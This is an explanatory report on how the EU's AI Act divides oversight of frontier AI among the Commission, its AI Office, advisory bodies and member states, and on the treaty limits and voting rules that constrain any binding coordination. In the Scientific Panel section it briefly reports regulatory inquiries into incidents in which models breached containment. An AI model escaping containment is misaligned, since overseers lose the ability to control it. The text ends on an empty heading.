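# Binding EU coordination of frontier AI oversight and the discretion of member states

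## Who makes and enforces AI rules in the European Union

The European Union (EU) consists of 27 states that make some of their laws in common, under treaties that each has ratified. Since August 2024 those laws have included the AI Act, a regulation that applies to any company that puts an AI product on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The Act divides oversight between the European Commission, which is the EU's executive, and national governments. The Commission directly supervises the developers of general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots and coding agents. National governments supervise most of the products and services that other businesses make with AI, and they retain control of defence and national security. Much of the argument about common European oversight of the most capable models concerns where this division lies and who could change it.

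### Frontier AI and its legal counterpart

"Frontier AI" is an industry and policy term that the AI Act does not define. The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement* describes it as advanced AI at the cutting edge of development. More precisely, it means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built directly on them.

The Act treats AI models and systems separately. An AI system is an application, such as a program that ranks job applicants. The Act bans a few practices involving systems, such as social scoring, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" uses, and requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI. Chapter V covers models. The amended text, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a general-purpose AI model as one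 that displays significant generality, competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many downstream applications.

The most important category in that group for frontier AI is the general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. Systemic risk is a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain. High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models.

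Under the consolidated law in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is classed as presenting systemic risk if technical evaluation shows high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes high-impact capabilities once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetical steps, such as multiplications). A chip that performs 10^15 of these a second would take about 317 years to reach the threshold, while ten thousand such chips running without a break would take under twelve days. A provider can contest the presumption, but according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), it must show from the model's capabilities that the model presents no systemic risk.

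The European Commission calls these "the most advanced models" in its guidance, but the category only roughly matches frontier AI. The compute threshold stays at 10^25 until the Commission amends it, even as new models advance the frontier. A model that once led the field can therefore remain in the category after newer ones have overtaken it. A developer with a training method that uses less compute could also reach the frontier below the threshold, and its model would enter the category only through evaluation or a Commission decision.

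Providers of systemic-risk models must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one, and must assess and mitigate its risks. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that runs a reference site on the Act, the duties on model providers began on 2 August 2025 and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

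### The institutions that make the law

The Commission has one member from each state, and its members may not take instructions from governments. It has a near-monopoly on proposing EU laws, oversees their application, and can take governments that break them to court. The Council of the European Union consists of one minister from each government, and its presidency passes to another state every six months. Citizens elect the European Parliament directly. Under the ordinary procedure, Parliament and the Council must both agree to a law, and either can amend the Commission's proposal.

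The European Council, which is separate from the Council, brings together the heads of state or government. It sets the EU's political direction and publishes conclusions, but it cannot adopt laws. The Court of Justice, in Luxembourg, decides what EU law means and annuls acts that exceed the EU's powers. It can order a government that ignores a judgment to pay a penalty, and it can cancel or change the fines the Commission imposes on model providers.

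The Digital Omnibus on AI, the regulation that amended the AI Act in 2026, passed through most of these institutions in about eight months. The Commission proposed it in November 2025. The draft in the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers laws on the internal market. Governments settled their negotiating position on 13 March 2026, according to the European Commission's *Seventh AI Board meeting* (2026). The final text is dated 8 July and entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The regulation postponed the obligations for high-risk systems and gave the Commission more AI systems to supervise.

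### Whom each instrument binds

An EU regulation applies directly to companies and governments in every member state, without the need for national legislation. The AI Act and the Digital Omnibus are regulations. A directive requires governments to achieve a result but lets them choose the form and method, so it normally applies to companies through national legislation. The AI Act uses the definition of critical infrastructure in a 2022 directive, under which each government identifies the critical operators in its territory.

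A decision by the Commission or another EU institution binds those it is addressed to. If the Commission designates a company's model as posing systemic risk, that designation is a decision and binds the company.

The Commission can adopt some binding acts alone, using powers given to it by an existing law. Implementing acts set uniform details for applying the law, and a committee of member-state representatives checks the drafts. The Commission used one, Implementing Regulation 2025/454, to set up the AI Act's Scientific Panel. An implementing regulation binds everyone within its scope, while an implementing decision binds its addressee. The Commission can also use delegated acts to supplement or amend non-essential parts of the law, unless Parliament or the Council objects. It can change the 10^25 threshold this way.

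A recommendation is not legally binding, though it may have indirect legal effects. A code of practice is also voluntary. Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which model providers can use to show that they meet legal duties that apply whether or not they sign it. The European Commission and the member states' representatives confirmed the code in August 2025 as an "adequate voluntary tool" for that purpose.

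Coordination can bind companies, governments or neither. Chapter V of the Act binds a developer in California but requires little of national governments. Article 65 requires every government to send an official with real powers at home to a common board, and it places no obligations on companies. Under the Digital Omnibus, this board must now adopt recommendations on AI literacy, which will bind neither governments nor companies. All three could be called common European oversight, so strong EU powers over OpenAI or Anthropic are poor evidence that a government must share a test result, staff an authority or follow a joint position in a crisis.

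### The bodies that apply the AI Act

The AI Office is part of the Commission, not an independent agency, and the Act treats every reference to it as a reference to the Commission. Under the law reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 88*, the Commission has exclusive powers to supervise and enforce Chapter V and must entrust that work to the AI Office. No national authority can open a parallel case against a provider under the same chapter. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that the office had 140 staff before its enforcement powers began, 40 of whom worked on AI safety.

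The office also supervises some applications. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) described the Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal as a further centralisation of enforcement. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, the office is responsible for systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and for systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. The office therefore normally supervises a chatbot from the company that trained its model, while a hospital-software firm that licenses the same model answers to a national authority. The exceptions are broad. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists AI in products under EU safety legislation, certain high-risk systems, and systems for law enforcement,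 border management, financial institutions and the courts.

Under the rules in the European Commission's *Article 65*, each member state designates one representative to the AI Board for a three-year term, renewable once. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, attends as an observer. The AI Office attends without a vote, provides the secretariat and prepares the agenda. The Board advises on guidelines and on draft delegated and implementing acts, and it helps national authorities apply the Act consistently, but it cannot fine a company or overrule a national authority. Governments have also used the Board to comment on a draft code of practice.

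Until now the Board's chair has changed every six months with the Council presidency. MLex's *EU AI regulators’ body set to change leadership structure to elected head* had announced an elected chair for early 2026, but governments could not agree on how to change the rules. *EU's AI regulatory body set to retain rotating leadership model until mid-2026* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported the delay in November 2025. On 18 November 2026, at a meeting chaired by the Irish presidency, the Board endorsed new rules of procedure under which its chair is elected for a two-year term. The first meeting under these rules is expected in early March 2027, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026).

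A chair with a two-year term can follow a file for four times as long as a rotating chair, which should help with work that outlasts a presidency. The change gives the Board no new powers. Under Article 65, the chair must still be a member-state representative, so neither a Commission official nor an outside expert can take the role.

The Scientific Panel provides technical advice. The Commission chooses its members, who may not take instructions from anyone. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) describes a panel of up to 60 experts on renewable two-year terms, with at least one and at most three from each EU or associated country, and at least 80% from those countries overall. The Commission appointed the first 60 on 1 June 2026. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category, a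 simple majority can send the AI Office a "qualified alert". The Commission decides whether to act on an alert. A third of the members can also ask for a formal demand for documents from a provider, but the AI Office may refuse.

The panel's early work has been closely related to enforcement. It contributed questions to the information requests that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which models had breached containment, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

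The Advisory Forum is broader and less involved in individual cases. The European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum* reports that the forum has 174 members from civil society, universities and industry, whom the Commission selected from more than 700 applications. The EU's cybersecurity agency (ENISA), its Fundamental Rights Agency and three standards organisations have permanent seats. On 16 November 2026 the members elected two co-chairs, one for commercial and one for non-commercial interests.

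National authorities do most of the daily supervision of AI applications. Under the Act, market surveillance authorities check systems on the market, while notifying authorities approve and monitor the organisations that certify high-risk systems. Each government chooses which bodies do this and how to fund them. In July 2026 Ireland set up a new body, the AI Office of Ireland, whose name is easily confused with that of the Commission's AI Office. The Irish Times' *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body* (2026) describes it as the country's central coordinating authority under the Act, with a second mandate to promote AI adoption. Other governments have chosen differently, and they were still comparing their experience of appointing authorities at the AI Board's November meeting.

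### Who holds which task

Penalties are divided in the same way as supervision. Model providers that ignore or mislead the Commission can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq. National governments write the penalty rules for the systems under national supervision, within the Act's limits.

According to the text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, the Act exempts AI systems only in so far as they are supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells the same system to an army and to banks must still comply with the Act when supplying the banks. Under a separate clause, the Act does not affect member states' national security powers, whichever body exercises them.

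Incidents and security tests are harder to assign to either the EU or the member states, because a single event can concern both. A provider of a systemic-risk model reports a serious incident to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. If the incident is a cyberattack, national response teams and police deal with the damage. The Commission can evaluate a model under the Act, and Agence Europe reports that Anthropic offered ENISA access to its Mythos model. National security agencies can run their own tests under national law.

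| Task | Who holds it | How the work divides |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for models | EU | Parliament and Council adopt them, so governments take part through the Council; the Commission can amend the thresholds |
| Enforcement against model providers | EU | The Commission alone, through the AI Office |
| Supervision of applications | Both | AI Office: systems from the model's own provider and systems in very large platforms, with exceptions. National authorities: the rest |
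| Penalties | Both | The Commission fines model providers and can penalise providers of the systems it supervises; member states penalise the others |
| Incident response | Both | The AI Office receives reports on systemic-risk models; national authorities handle other AI systems, and national teams contain attacks |
| Security testing | Both | The Commission can evaluate models under the Act; national agencies test for their own security purposes |
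| Military use | Member states | The AI Act exempts systems in so far as their use is exclusively military |

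## What the treaties allow the EU to impose

The EU can change this division of tasks only within the powers that its member states have given it by treaty. Suppose a government's security agency finds that a new frontier model can break into the software that runs a power grid. One EU law could require the government to share its evaluation with the AI Office and the other 26 governments. Another could require the model's developer to hand over its own evaluation of the same capability. European officials would learn much the same thing from either evaluation. The developer's duty fits fairly comfortably within existing EU powers, but the government's duty conflicts with treaty articles that let a state withhold its security information.

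### Conferral, subsidiarity and proportionality

Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union sets the general limits on EU power. Under the principle of conferral, the EU may act only where the treaties give it a power, and every other power stays with the member states. Each EU law therefore names a legal basis, the treaty article that gives the EU the power to adopt it and sets the procedure for doing so. If the legal basis is wrong, the Court of Justice can annul the law, however many governments voted for it.

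Subsidiarity applies wherever the EU and its members share a power, as they do over the internal market. The EU should then act only if member states cannot achieve the aim well enough on their own and the scale or effects of the problem make EU action more effective. Under proportionality, a law's content and form must not exceed what its aim requires.

Both hypothetical laws have a strong case on subsidiarity. A developer can release a model in all 27 member states on the same day, and 27 separate requests for the same evaluation would waste time for developers and governments. A government can share its own tests but cannot require other member states to share theirs, so only a common rule can make the sharing mutual. Proportionality depends more on how the laws are drafted. A duty to hand over test results and methods is easier to defend than a duty to hand over the model, which is probably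 the company's most valuable trade secret.

Under a protocol to the treaties, national parliaments have eight weeks after receiving a proposed EU law to object to it on subsidiarity grounds. Each parliament has two votes, one per chamber if it has two chambers, for a total of 54. If objections reach a third of the votes, or a quarter for proposals on police and criminal justice, the Commission must review the proposal. It may then keep, amend or withdraw it, but must give reasons. Under the ordinary legislative procedure, if objections exceed half of the votes and the Commission still keeps the proposal, 55% of the Council's members or a majority of the votes cast in the European Parliament can stop it.

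Parliaments have seldom got that far. Between 2012 and 2016 they forced three reviews, over the right to strike, a European public prosecutor and the pay of workers posted abroad, and the Commission withdrew only the proposal on strikes. The procedure covers only subsidiarity, so a parliament that thinks an AI law is unwise has to work through its own government. In the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), for instance, Estonia commented on the Digital Omnibus under a "parliamentary scrutiny reservation", which a government uses when it cannot yet commit itself because its parliament still has to examine the text. After a law is adopted, a parliament can have its government challenge it before the Court on subsidiarity grounds.

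The Commission sometimes argues subsidiarity only briefly. Its Omnibus proposal, which the Council of the European Union circulated in November 2025, argued in two sentences that the EU had to amend the AI Act because the EU had adopted it. This is correct, since no national parliament can amend an EU regulation, but it does not explain why the AI Office should take over the supervision of some AI systems from national authorities. The same proposal estimated that this transfer would require 53 full-time staff.

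### What Article 114 permits

The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, though its restrictions on police use of biometric identification also rely on Article 16, on data protection. Article 114 allows Parliament and the Council to adopt measures that bring national laws closer together to establish the internal market or make it work. When the Commission proposes such measures on health, safety, the environment or consumer protection, it must start from a high level of protection. Once the EU has legislated on a point, member states may no longer make conflicting rules on it. A government outvoted on an Article 114 law is still bound by it, so governments have a strong reason to contest the article's reach in court.

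The leading judgment is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Germany v Parliament and Council* (2000), usually called *Tobacco Advertising*, which concerned what is now Article 114. A 1998 directive had banned almost all tobacco advertising and sponsorship. The treaty excluded EU harmonisation of laws that protect human health, and Germany argued that the directive's "centre of gravity" was health, despite its stated trade aims.

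The Court annulled the directive because it did not meet the conditions of Article 114, not because it had a health purpose. The Court held that public health can be a decisive factor in what a law requires once the law meets those conditions. Article 114 gives the EU no general power to regulate the internal market. A measure must genuinely aim to improve the market, and differences between national rules and an abstract risk to trade are not enough to justify it. The EU may act against future obstacles to trade if they are likely and the measure aims to prevent them. If it relies on distorted competition instead, the distortion must be appreciable.

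Under these conditions, the Court found, the EU could have banned tobacco advertising in the press, because magazines carrying it crossed borders and governments were increasingly restricting it. But banning it on posters, parasols and hotel ashtrays did nothing to help trade in those products. The directive also allowed governments to set stricter rules and did not guarantee that products that complied could move freely. The Court could not remove the unlawful parts without rewriting the directive, so it annulled all of it. The EU replaced it with a narrower one, which survived a second German challenge in 2006.

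The AI Act avoids the most obvious of these faults. Its first recital commits the EU to the free movement of AI goods and services and rules out national restrictions that the Act does not authorise. Companies also readily sell models across borders.

Ten years after *Tobacco Advertising*, the Court took a generous view of how likely future obstacles have to be. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Roaming Regulation is valid* (2010) summarises its judgment in *Vodafone*, a case that four mobile operators brought against EU price caps on calls made abroad. The average call cost €1.15 a minute, more than five times the cost of providing the wholesale service. Governments were under pressure to act, and the Court thought they would probably cap retail prices in different ways while leaving wholesale charges alone, which was enough to justify using Article 114. On proportionality,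 the judges noted that the Commission had made an exhaustive study of the alternatives and that the caps would expire. On subsidiarity, they reasoned more briefly that the EU could reasonably prefer a single framework because wholesale and retail prices depended on each other.

A new duty on frontier developers would need evidence of the same kind, such as national bills with incompatible testing requirements. It would also be legally safer if the Commission prepared an impact assessment. The Commission prepared none for the Digital Omnibus because it considered the amendments technical and saw no options worth comparing. It could not easily give the same reasons for a law that required companies to hand over sensitive evaluations.

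Article 114 can also support a new EU body. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 2 May 2006* (2006) decided the United Kingdom's challenge to the creation of ENISA, the cybersecurity agency. The United Kingdom did not object to the agency itself. It argued that the EU harmonises laws only when it does something the member states could have done by simultaneously passing identical laws, and that no set of national laws can create a European advisory body. It wanted the EU to use the treaty's residual clause instead, which required unanimity in the Council, as the legal news service Out-Law reported.

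The Court rejected the British test and held that the EU may create a body to help apply harmonised rules, as long as its tasks are closely linked to those rules. Several telecommunications directives already contained security duties, and the technology was complex and changing quickly, so governments would probably apply the directives differently without common advice. The judges also noted that the EU had set up the agency for only five years and had ordered an evaluation before deciding on its future.

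The ENISA judgment is a close precedent for a European centre of AI evaluators because it involved security expertise, fast-moving technology and a body that supports existing market rules. But ENISA's original tasks were mostly advice, analysis and information exchange, so the judgment does not by itself support a body that can order a company to withdraw a model.

### Laws aimed mainly at security or catastrophe

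*Tobacco Advertising* allows a market law to pursue safety vigorously. It is less clear whether a law counts as a market law if hardly anyone would have written it to help the market, as might be true of a law to prevent AI-assisted attacks on power grids. The Court's judgments on security measures suggest that the answer depends largely on whose conduct the law regulates.

The EU lost one of these cases in 2006. After the September 2001 attacks, the United States demanded passenger records from airlines, and the EU concluded an agreement allowing the transfers. According to the UK Parliament's *Select Committee on European Union Twenty-First Report*, Advocate General Léger, an independent adviser to the Court of Justice of the European Union, considered the market article a defective basis for the agreement. EU data-protection law at the time excluded processing that concerned public security,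 and the Court held that the market article could not support an agreement about such processing.

In 2009 the Court upheld a directive that required telephone and internet companies to store communications records for possible use by the police. Ireland argued that its real purpose was to fight crime. The Court replied that the directive regulated the companies' activities, for which national rules and costs differed, and left police access to other laws. Although the legal basis was valid, the Court struck down the directive in 2014 because blanket storage interfered too much with privacy. The Czech Republic lost a case similar to Ireland's in 2019, over stricter gun rules that the EU had adopted after terrorist attacks in Paris. The EU already had a firearms directive based on the market article, and the Court held that the EU could update it to deal with new dangers.

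Under these cases, amending the AI Act is legally safer than writing a separate security law. The Act already regulates systemic risk in models on the EU market, and an amendment that required tougher evaluations as models became more capable would resemble the gun rules. The argument against using Article 114 is stronger for a model that a developer trains and uses only in-house. A rule for such a model might prevent a disaster, but like the ban on ashtrays it would not help anyone to trade. A defender of the rule could answer that developers use in-house models to build the products they sell. Under *Tobacco Advertising*, a law may also include provisions that do nothing for trade if they stop companies from circumventing the ones that do. No court has tested either argument on AI. A later section covers how far the AI Act now exempts testing before release.

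Some responses to catastrophe fall outside Article 114. Article 196 of the same treaty lets the EU support national civil protection (preparing for and responding to disasters) but excludes harmonisation of national laws. The Court warned in *Tobacco Advertising* that the EU may not use another article to get round such an exclusion. The EU could therefore require a developer to report a dangerous capability, but it would struggle to dictate how the emergency services of 27 member states must respond.

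On this reading, the developer's duty to share is an ordinary market rule with a security purpose, much like the storage duty of 2009. The government's duty looks more like the passenger-data case because it regulates what a public agency does with its own secrets. If the model is on sale in the EU, supporters of the government's duty could still defend it under Article 114 by arguing, as the Commission did for ENISA, that shared knowledge helps authorities apply harmonised rules consistently. But they would also have to overcome the national security reservation.

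### The national security reservation

Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union requires the EU to respect the essential functions of the state, and provides that national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows a member state to withhold information if it considers that disclosure would be contrary to the essential interests of its security.

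The word "considers" in Article 346 gives governments wide but not unlimited discretion. In 2018 the Court ruled against Austria, which had hired one company to print passports and other official documents without a public tender, citing the need for secrecy. The Court interprets the exception strictly, and Austria had not shown that a tender with confidentiality conditions would have failed to protect its interests. A government that refused to share any AI evaluations, even routine tests of chatbots, might lose for the same reason. An intelligence service's test of a model against the national power grid is much closer to the core of Article 346 than a printing contract.

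Article 2(3) of the AI Act brings the reservation into AI law. It contains both the clause that protects national security powers and the military exemption. The clause covers any body that a government entrusts with national security work, including a private laboratory that tests models for an intelligence service. The exemption also applies regardless of who carries out the activity, but it refers to AI systems, so a developer still has duties for a general-purpose model that it also sells to the public.

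Several governments have argued that the reservation in Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union puts certain duties of ordinary companies outside EU law. The Court rejected this argument in two judgments of 6 October 2020. *Privacy International* (C-623/17) concerned a British law that let ministers order telecoms companies to send bulk records of their customers' communications to the security and intelligence agencies. *La Quadrature du Net* (C-511/18) concerned French rules that made companies keep and analyse such records, partly to detect terrorism.

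The Court disagreed, holding that a government does not escape EU law merely because it acted to protect national security. An EU directive on how telecoms companies handled customer data still applied when a government ordered them to store the data or pass it on. The directive does not apply where a government's own agencies intercept communications without placing duties on companies. The Court also accepted that security can justify a great deal within EU law. A government facing a serious threat that is genuine and present or foreseeable may order general retention of records for a limited period, if a court or an independent body can review the order.

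The judges reconciled this with the passenger-data case, in which private airlines had also transferred the data, by relying on a difference in wording. The older data-protection directive excluded processing for public security whoever carried it out, whereas the telecoms directive excluded only the activities of the state. The AI Act's military exemption resembles the older directive in this respect. The 2020 judgments therefore do not bring a purely military contractor within the Act, but they make it hard for a government to exempt a commercial developer.

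The French government asked the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, to declare that the Court of Justice had exceeded its powers in these judgments. The Conseil d'État refused in April 2021, but it reserved the right to set EU law aside where applying it would leave constitutional requirements such as national security without effective protection. A government that fought a duty to disclose could therefore expect at least some sympathy from its own judges.

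Suppose the developer in the example is European and its home government orders it to keep the power-grid evaluation secret. Under the 2020 judgments, merely invoking security would not cancel the developer's EU duty. The government would have to justify the secrecy, and the Court would examine whether it was necessary. The government would have a better text to rely on than in the telecoms cases, because Article 2(3) expressly protects its national security powers, but the outcome is uncertain.

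The position is reversed for the duty on governments. Even if the EU could adopt it under Article 114, each government could invoke Article 346 to withhold a particular evaluation, and its claim would be most convincing for the evaluations most worth sharing. The EU could exempt security information, but the duty would then be weakest for the results that other governments most need. A more promising law would bind civilian market surveillance authorities, whose powers to test AI systems come from EU law, and let intelligence services share voluntarily.

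### What the EU may delegate to an agency

Whichever duty the EU imposed, someone would have to receive the evaluations and decide how to act on them. If that body were an independent agency, it would face further limits that originate in a 1950s dispute about scrap metal. Patrin (2021), in *The Court of Justice in the Archives Project*, reconstructs the case from the Court's files. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, had allowed two private-law bodies in Brussels to run a scheme that kept scrap prices under control, to which steel companies had to contribute. Two Italian sister companies named Meroni contested their bills, partly because nobody had properly explained the figures.

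The Court annulled the payment orders in 1958 and distinguished two kinds of delegation. An institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if judges can review their use against objective criteria, but not a wide discretion to make economic policy, because that shifts responsibility to a body that the treaties did not create for the purpose. Patrin found that the Court had raised the argument about the balance between institutions on its own initiative. The Advocate General had been much less worried about delegation itself and mainly wanted to ensure that companies could still challenge the results in court. In *Romano* (1981), the Court added that a body of this kind could not adopt acts with the force of law.

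By 2012 the EU wanted an agency that could act quickly in a financial crisis, so it gave the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) power to restrict short selling, in which traders sell shares they do not own and profit if the price falls. The United Kingdom challenged the power. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-270/12* (2013), Advocate General Jääskinen argued that the judges should annul it because it went beyond what the EU could adopt as a harmonising measure under Article 114.

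The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the power the following year. *Judgment in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014) lists the conditions that persuaded the Court. ESMA could intervene only if a threat to financial markets or stability had cross-border implications and national authorities had not acted or had acted inadequately. It had to consult the EU's systemic-risk board, notify the national authorities and review each measure at least every three months. The Commission could specify the criteria further. The Court also held that harmonising measures under Article 114 can be addressed to parties other than member states, so the EU could let ESMA address decisions to individual market participants as a last resort.

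Scholars disagree about how much of the old doctrine is left. *A Judicial Re-Thinking on the Delegation of Powers to European Agencies* (2019) welcomes the judgment as making *Meroni* more flexible and superseding *Romano*. The European Law Blog's *The legal limits to 'agencification' in the EU?* (2014) is more cautious, arguing that the Court upheld the powers because they were executive and clearly defined, and that the current treaties expressly permit agencies to adopt acts of general application. Simoncini (2025), in *Eroding Meroni*, agrees that the limits have eroded but finds the Court's treatment of *Romano* underdeveloped. She also objects that the judges still separate technical tasks from political ones and have not explained how to recognise discretion that is neither purely technical nor political.

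That objection matters a good deal for AI because deciding whether a risk is tolerable is partly a political question, even when technical tests can show that a model can write working attack code. An agency could probably suspend a model for three months if it failed a published test and no national authority had acted. A general mandate to keep unacceptably dangerous models off the market would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge. An agency that only received evaluations and passed them on to authorised officials would need little discretion, so *Meroni* would hardly restrict it.

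The EU can also give an agency influence over decisions it cannot take alone. In June 2017 the Single Resolution Board, an agency that deals with failing banks, decided to sell Spain's Banco Popular to a competitor for one euro. According to Simoncini, the Commission approved the decision less than an hour later. Shareholders and creditors complained that the Commission had merely rubber-stamped it. The General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, accepted the approval because Commission officials had taken part informally in the Board's work and could make up their own minds. On appeal, the Court of Justice held that the technical and discretionary parts of the Board's scheme were inseparable. It treated the Board's decision as preparatory, so those affected had to challenge the Commission's approval instead.

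An AI agency could work in the same way, drafting restrictions that the Commission then adopts, and this can evidently be fast. Brito Bastos, whom Simoncini cites, objects that when the Commission simply refers to the agency's reasons, nobody can tell whether the Commission exercised its own judgement. The agency would also lose much of the independence it was created to have, since the Commission could refuse to endorse its drafts.

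*Meroni* does not restrict the AI Office, because the Office is a department of the Commission. When the Commission has its own staff enforce Chapter V, it keeps its powers within the institution, and a developer can challenge the resulting decision as the Commission's own. The rule that commissioners take decisions collectively does limit the Office. In 1986 the Court accepted that a single commissioner could order an inspection of a company on behalf of the others. In 1994 it held that the commissioners themselves had to adopt both a decision finding that companies had broken competition law and the reasons for it. On that precedent, officials in the AI Office could investigate a developer and draft a fine, but the commissioners, who are also responsible for industrial and trade policy, would have to adopt it.

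## How a binding proposal passes or fails

The legal basis of an EU law also determines how many governments have to agree to it. Article 114, the most likely basis for a law on frontier AI, lets a large majority of governments overrule the rest. Some other treaty articles give every government a veto, and one lets governments act in an emergency without Parliament.

### From proposal to law

Only the Commission can propose a law under Article 114. Governments and Parliament may ask for one, but the Commission can decline, so an idea can fail before anyone votes on it. Governments and companies therefore lobby the Commission before it makes a proposal. *What's Driving the EU's AI Act Shake-Up?* (Besliu, 2025) described their positions six days before the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI. Denmark wanted the EU to decide which of its digital rules to keep, revise or repeal. Germany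 had sent the Commission a non-paper, an informal discussion document, opposing any fundamental change to the AI Act. Fifty-six European AI companies had publicly asked the Commission to pause and simplify parts of the Act.

Once the Commission publishes a proposal, the Council and Parliament each prepare their own version. In the Council, officials from the 27 governments go through the text article by article in a working group. The government holding the presidency chairs the group, collects written comments and drafts "compromise texts". Disputes the group cannot resolve go to the governments' ambassadors in Brussels, who meet in a committee called Coreper, and then to ministers.

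The presidency chooses which comments to adopt, so it has a good deal of influence over how far the text departs from the Commission's version. Under the treaty, the Council can amend a proposal against the Commission's wishes only by unanimity, and the Commission can withdraw a proposal that the amendments would distort. In practice, the Commission usually accepts a weaker text rather than lose the law.

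A proposal can also stall in the Council or Parliament, because the treaty sets no deadline for their first reading. In September 2022 the Commission proposed a directive on liability for damage caused by AI. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

In Parliament, one or more committees amend the proposal, and the full chamber can then adopt a position by a simple majority of the votes cast. Negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission then meet in private to agree on a single text. In these meetings, called trilogues, they often settle several disputes as a package, so they can trade away a provision even if it has majority support in both Parliament and the Council. The agreed text is provisional until Parliament and the Council have each voted for it.

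Most laws pass at this stage. If the negotiators fail, the treaty provides for a second reading, in which each institution has three months, extendable by one. Parliament can reject the proposal at that point with a majority of all its members. Otherwise a conciliation committee has six weeks, extendable to eight, to agree on a joint text, and the proposal fails if the committee cannot agree.

### The voting arithmetic

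A law under Article 114 needs a qualified majority in the Council. At least 15 of the 27 governments must support it, and their countries must contain at least 65% of the EU's population. The EU had about 450 million people in January 2025, so the supporters need to represent about 293 million. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

Opponents can block a law in two ways. Any 13 governments can block it, even those of the 13 smallest states, which together have less than a tenth of the EU's population. A smaller group can block it if its countries contain more than 35% of the population, or about 158 million people, though the treaty requires at least four states.

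Germany has about 84 million people, France 69 million and Italy 59 million. Together they make up about 47% of the EU's population, far more than the 35% needed to block a law, but a blocking minority must also include at least four states. If the other 24 governments all vote in favour, the law passes, even though they represent only about 53% of the population. The three could block it with the support of any one other state, even Malta, which has fewer than 600,000 people.

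Governments usually negotiate until nearly all of them can accept a text, and many laws pass without a vote against. The voting arithmetic still matters during the negotiations because it determines whose objections the presidency can ignore.

### When every government must agree

Article 352 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which the United Kingdom wanted the EU to use for ENISA, lets the EU pursue one of its objectives where the treaties provide no specific power. The Council must act unanimously and Parliament must consent. Under German law, Germany's representative may agree only after the German parliament has passed a law authorising it. An AI agency whose tasks went well beyond helping to apply market rules might need Article 352, and any of the 27 governments could then prevent its creation.

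Foreign and security policy also generally requires unanimity, and the EU cannot adopt legislation in that field. Governments could use this policy to agree a common position for talks with the United States or China on AI, or to impose sanctions on a group that had used a frontier model in a cyberattack. A government can abstain without blocking a decision, and it need not apply the decision if it makes a formal declaration when abstaining. Where unanimity is required, any government can still veto a decision, as Hungary repeatedly did after 2022 to delay sanctions on Russia and aid to Ukraine.

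### Emergency measures without Parliament

Under Article 122(1) of the same treaty, the Council may adopt measures "appropriate to the economic situation", particularly if severe difficulties arise in the supply of certain products, such as energy. Under Article 122(2), it may give financial help to a member state facing severe difficulties because of a natural disaster or an exceptional event beyond its control. In both cases the Commission proposes and the Council decides by qualified majority. Parliament has no vote, though the Council's president must inform it of any financial help.

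In 2025 the EU used Article 122 as the legal basis for SAFE (Security Action for Europe), a regulation that lets it borrow up to €150 billion to lend to governments for defence purchases. The Commission proposed it on 19 March and the Council adopted it on 27 May. Parliament's legal affairs committee had unanimously rejected this use of Article 122 in April. In August Parliament, which objected to the legal basis but not to the loans, asked the Court of Justice to annul the regulation.

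Supporters of SAFE could point to Russia's war and to shortages of military equipment that the European defence industry could not quickly fill. But the regulation's loans are available until the end of 2030, which makes it look more like industrial policy than a response to an emergency. The text of Article 122 sets no maximum duration, but the Court said in its 2012 *Pringle* judgment that the EU could not have used the article's second paragraph to create a permanent fund for the stability of the euro area.

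Governments can also use Article 122 to avoid a veto. In December 2025 they used it to immobilise Russian central bank assets in the EU indefinitely. They had previously needed a unanimous vote every six months to renew the freeze, so one government could have ended it.

After an AI-assisted attack on European banks, the Council might use Article 122 to impose temporary duties on companies or to help the countries worst affected. A permanent requirement for developers to submit frontier models for testing would be much harder to justify under Article 122. Leaving out Parliament would save time, but the regime would start with a lawsuit over its validity, which would give developers less reason to invest in complying.

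### The Digital Omnibus on AI

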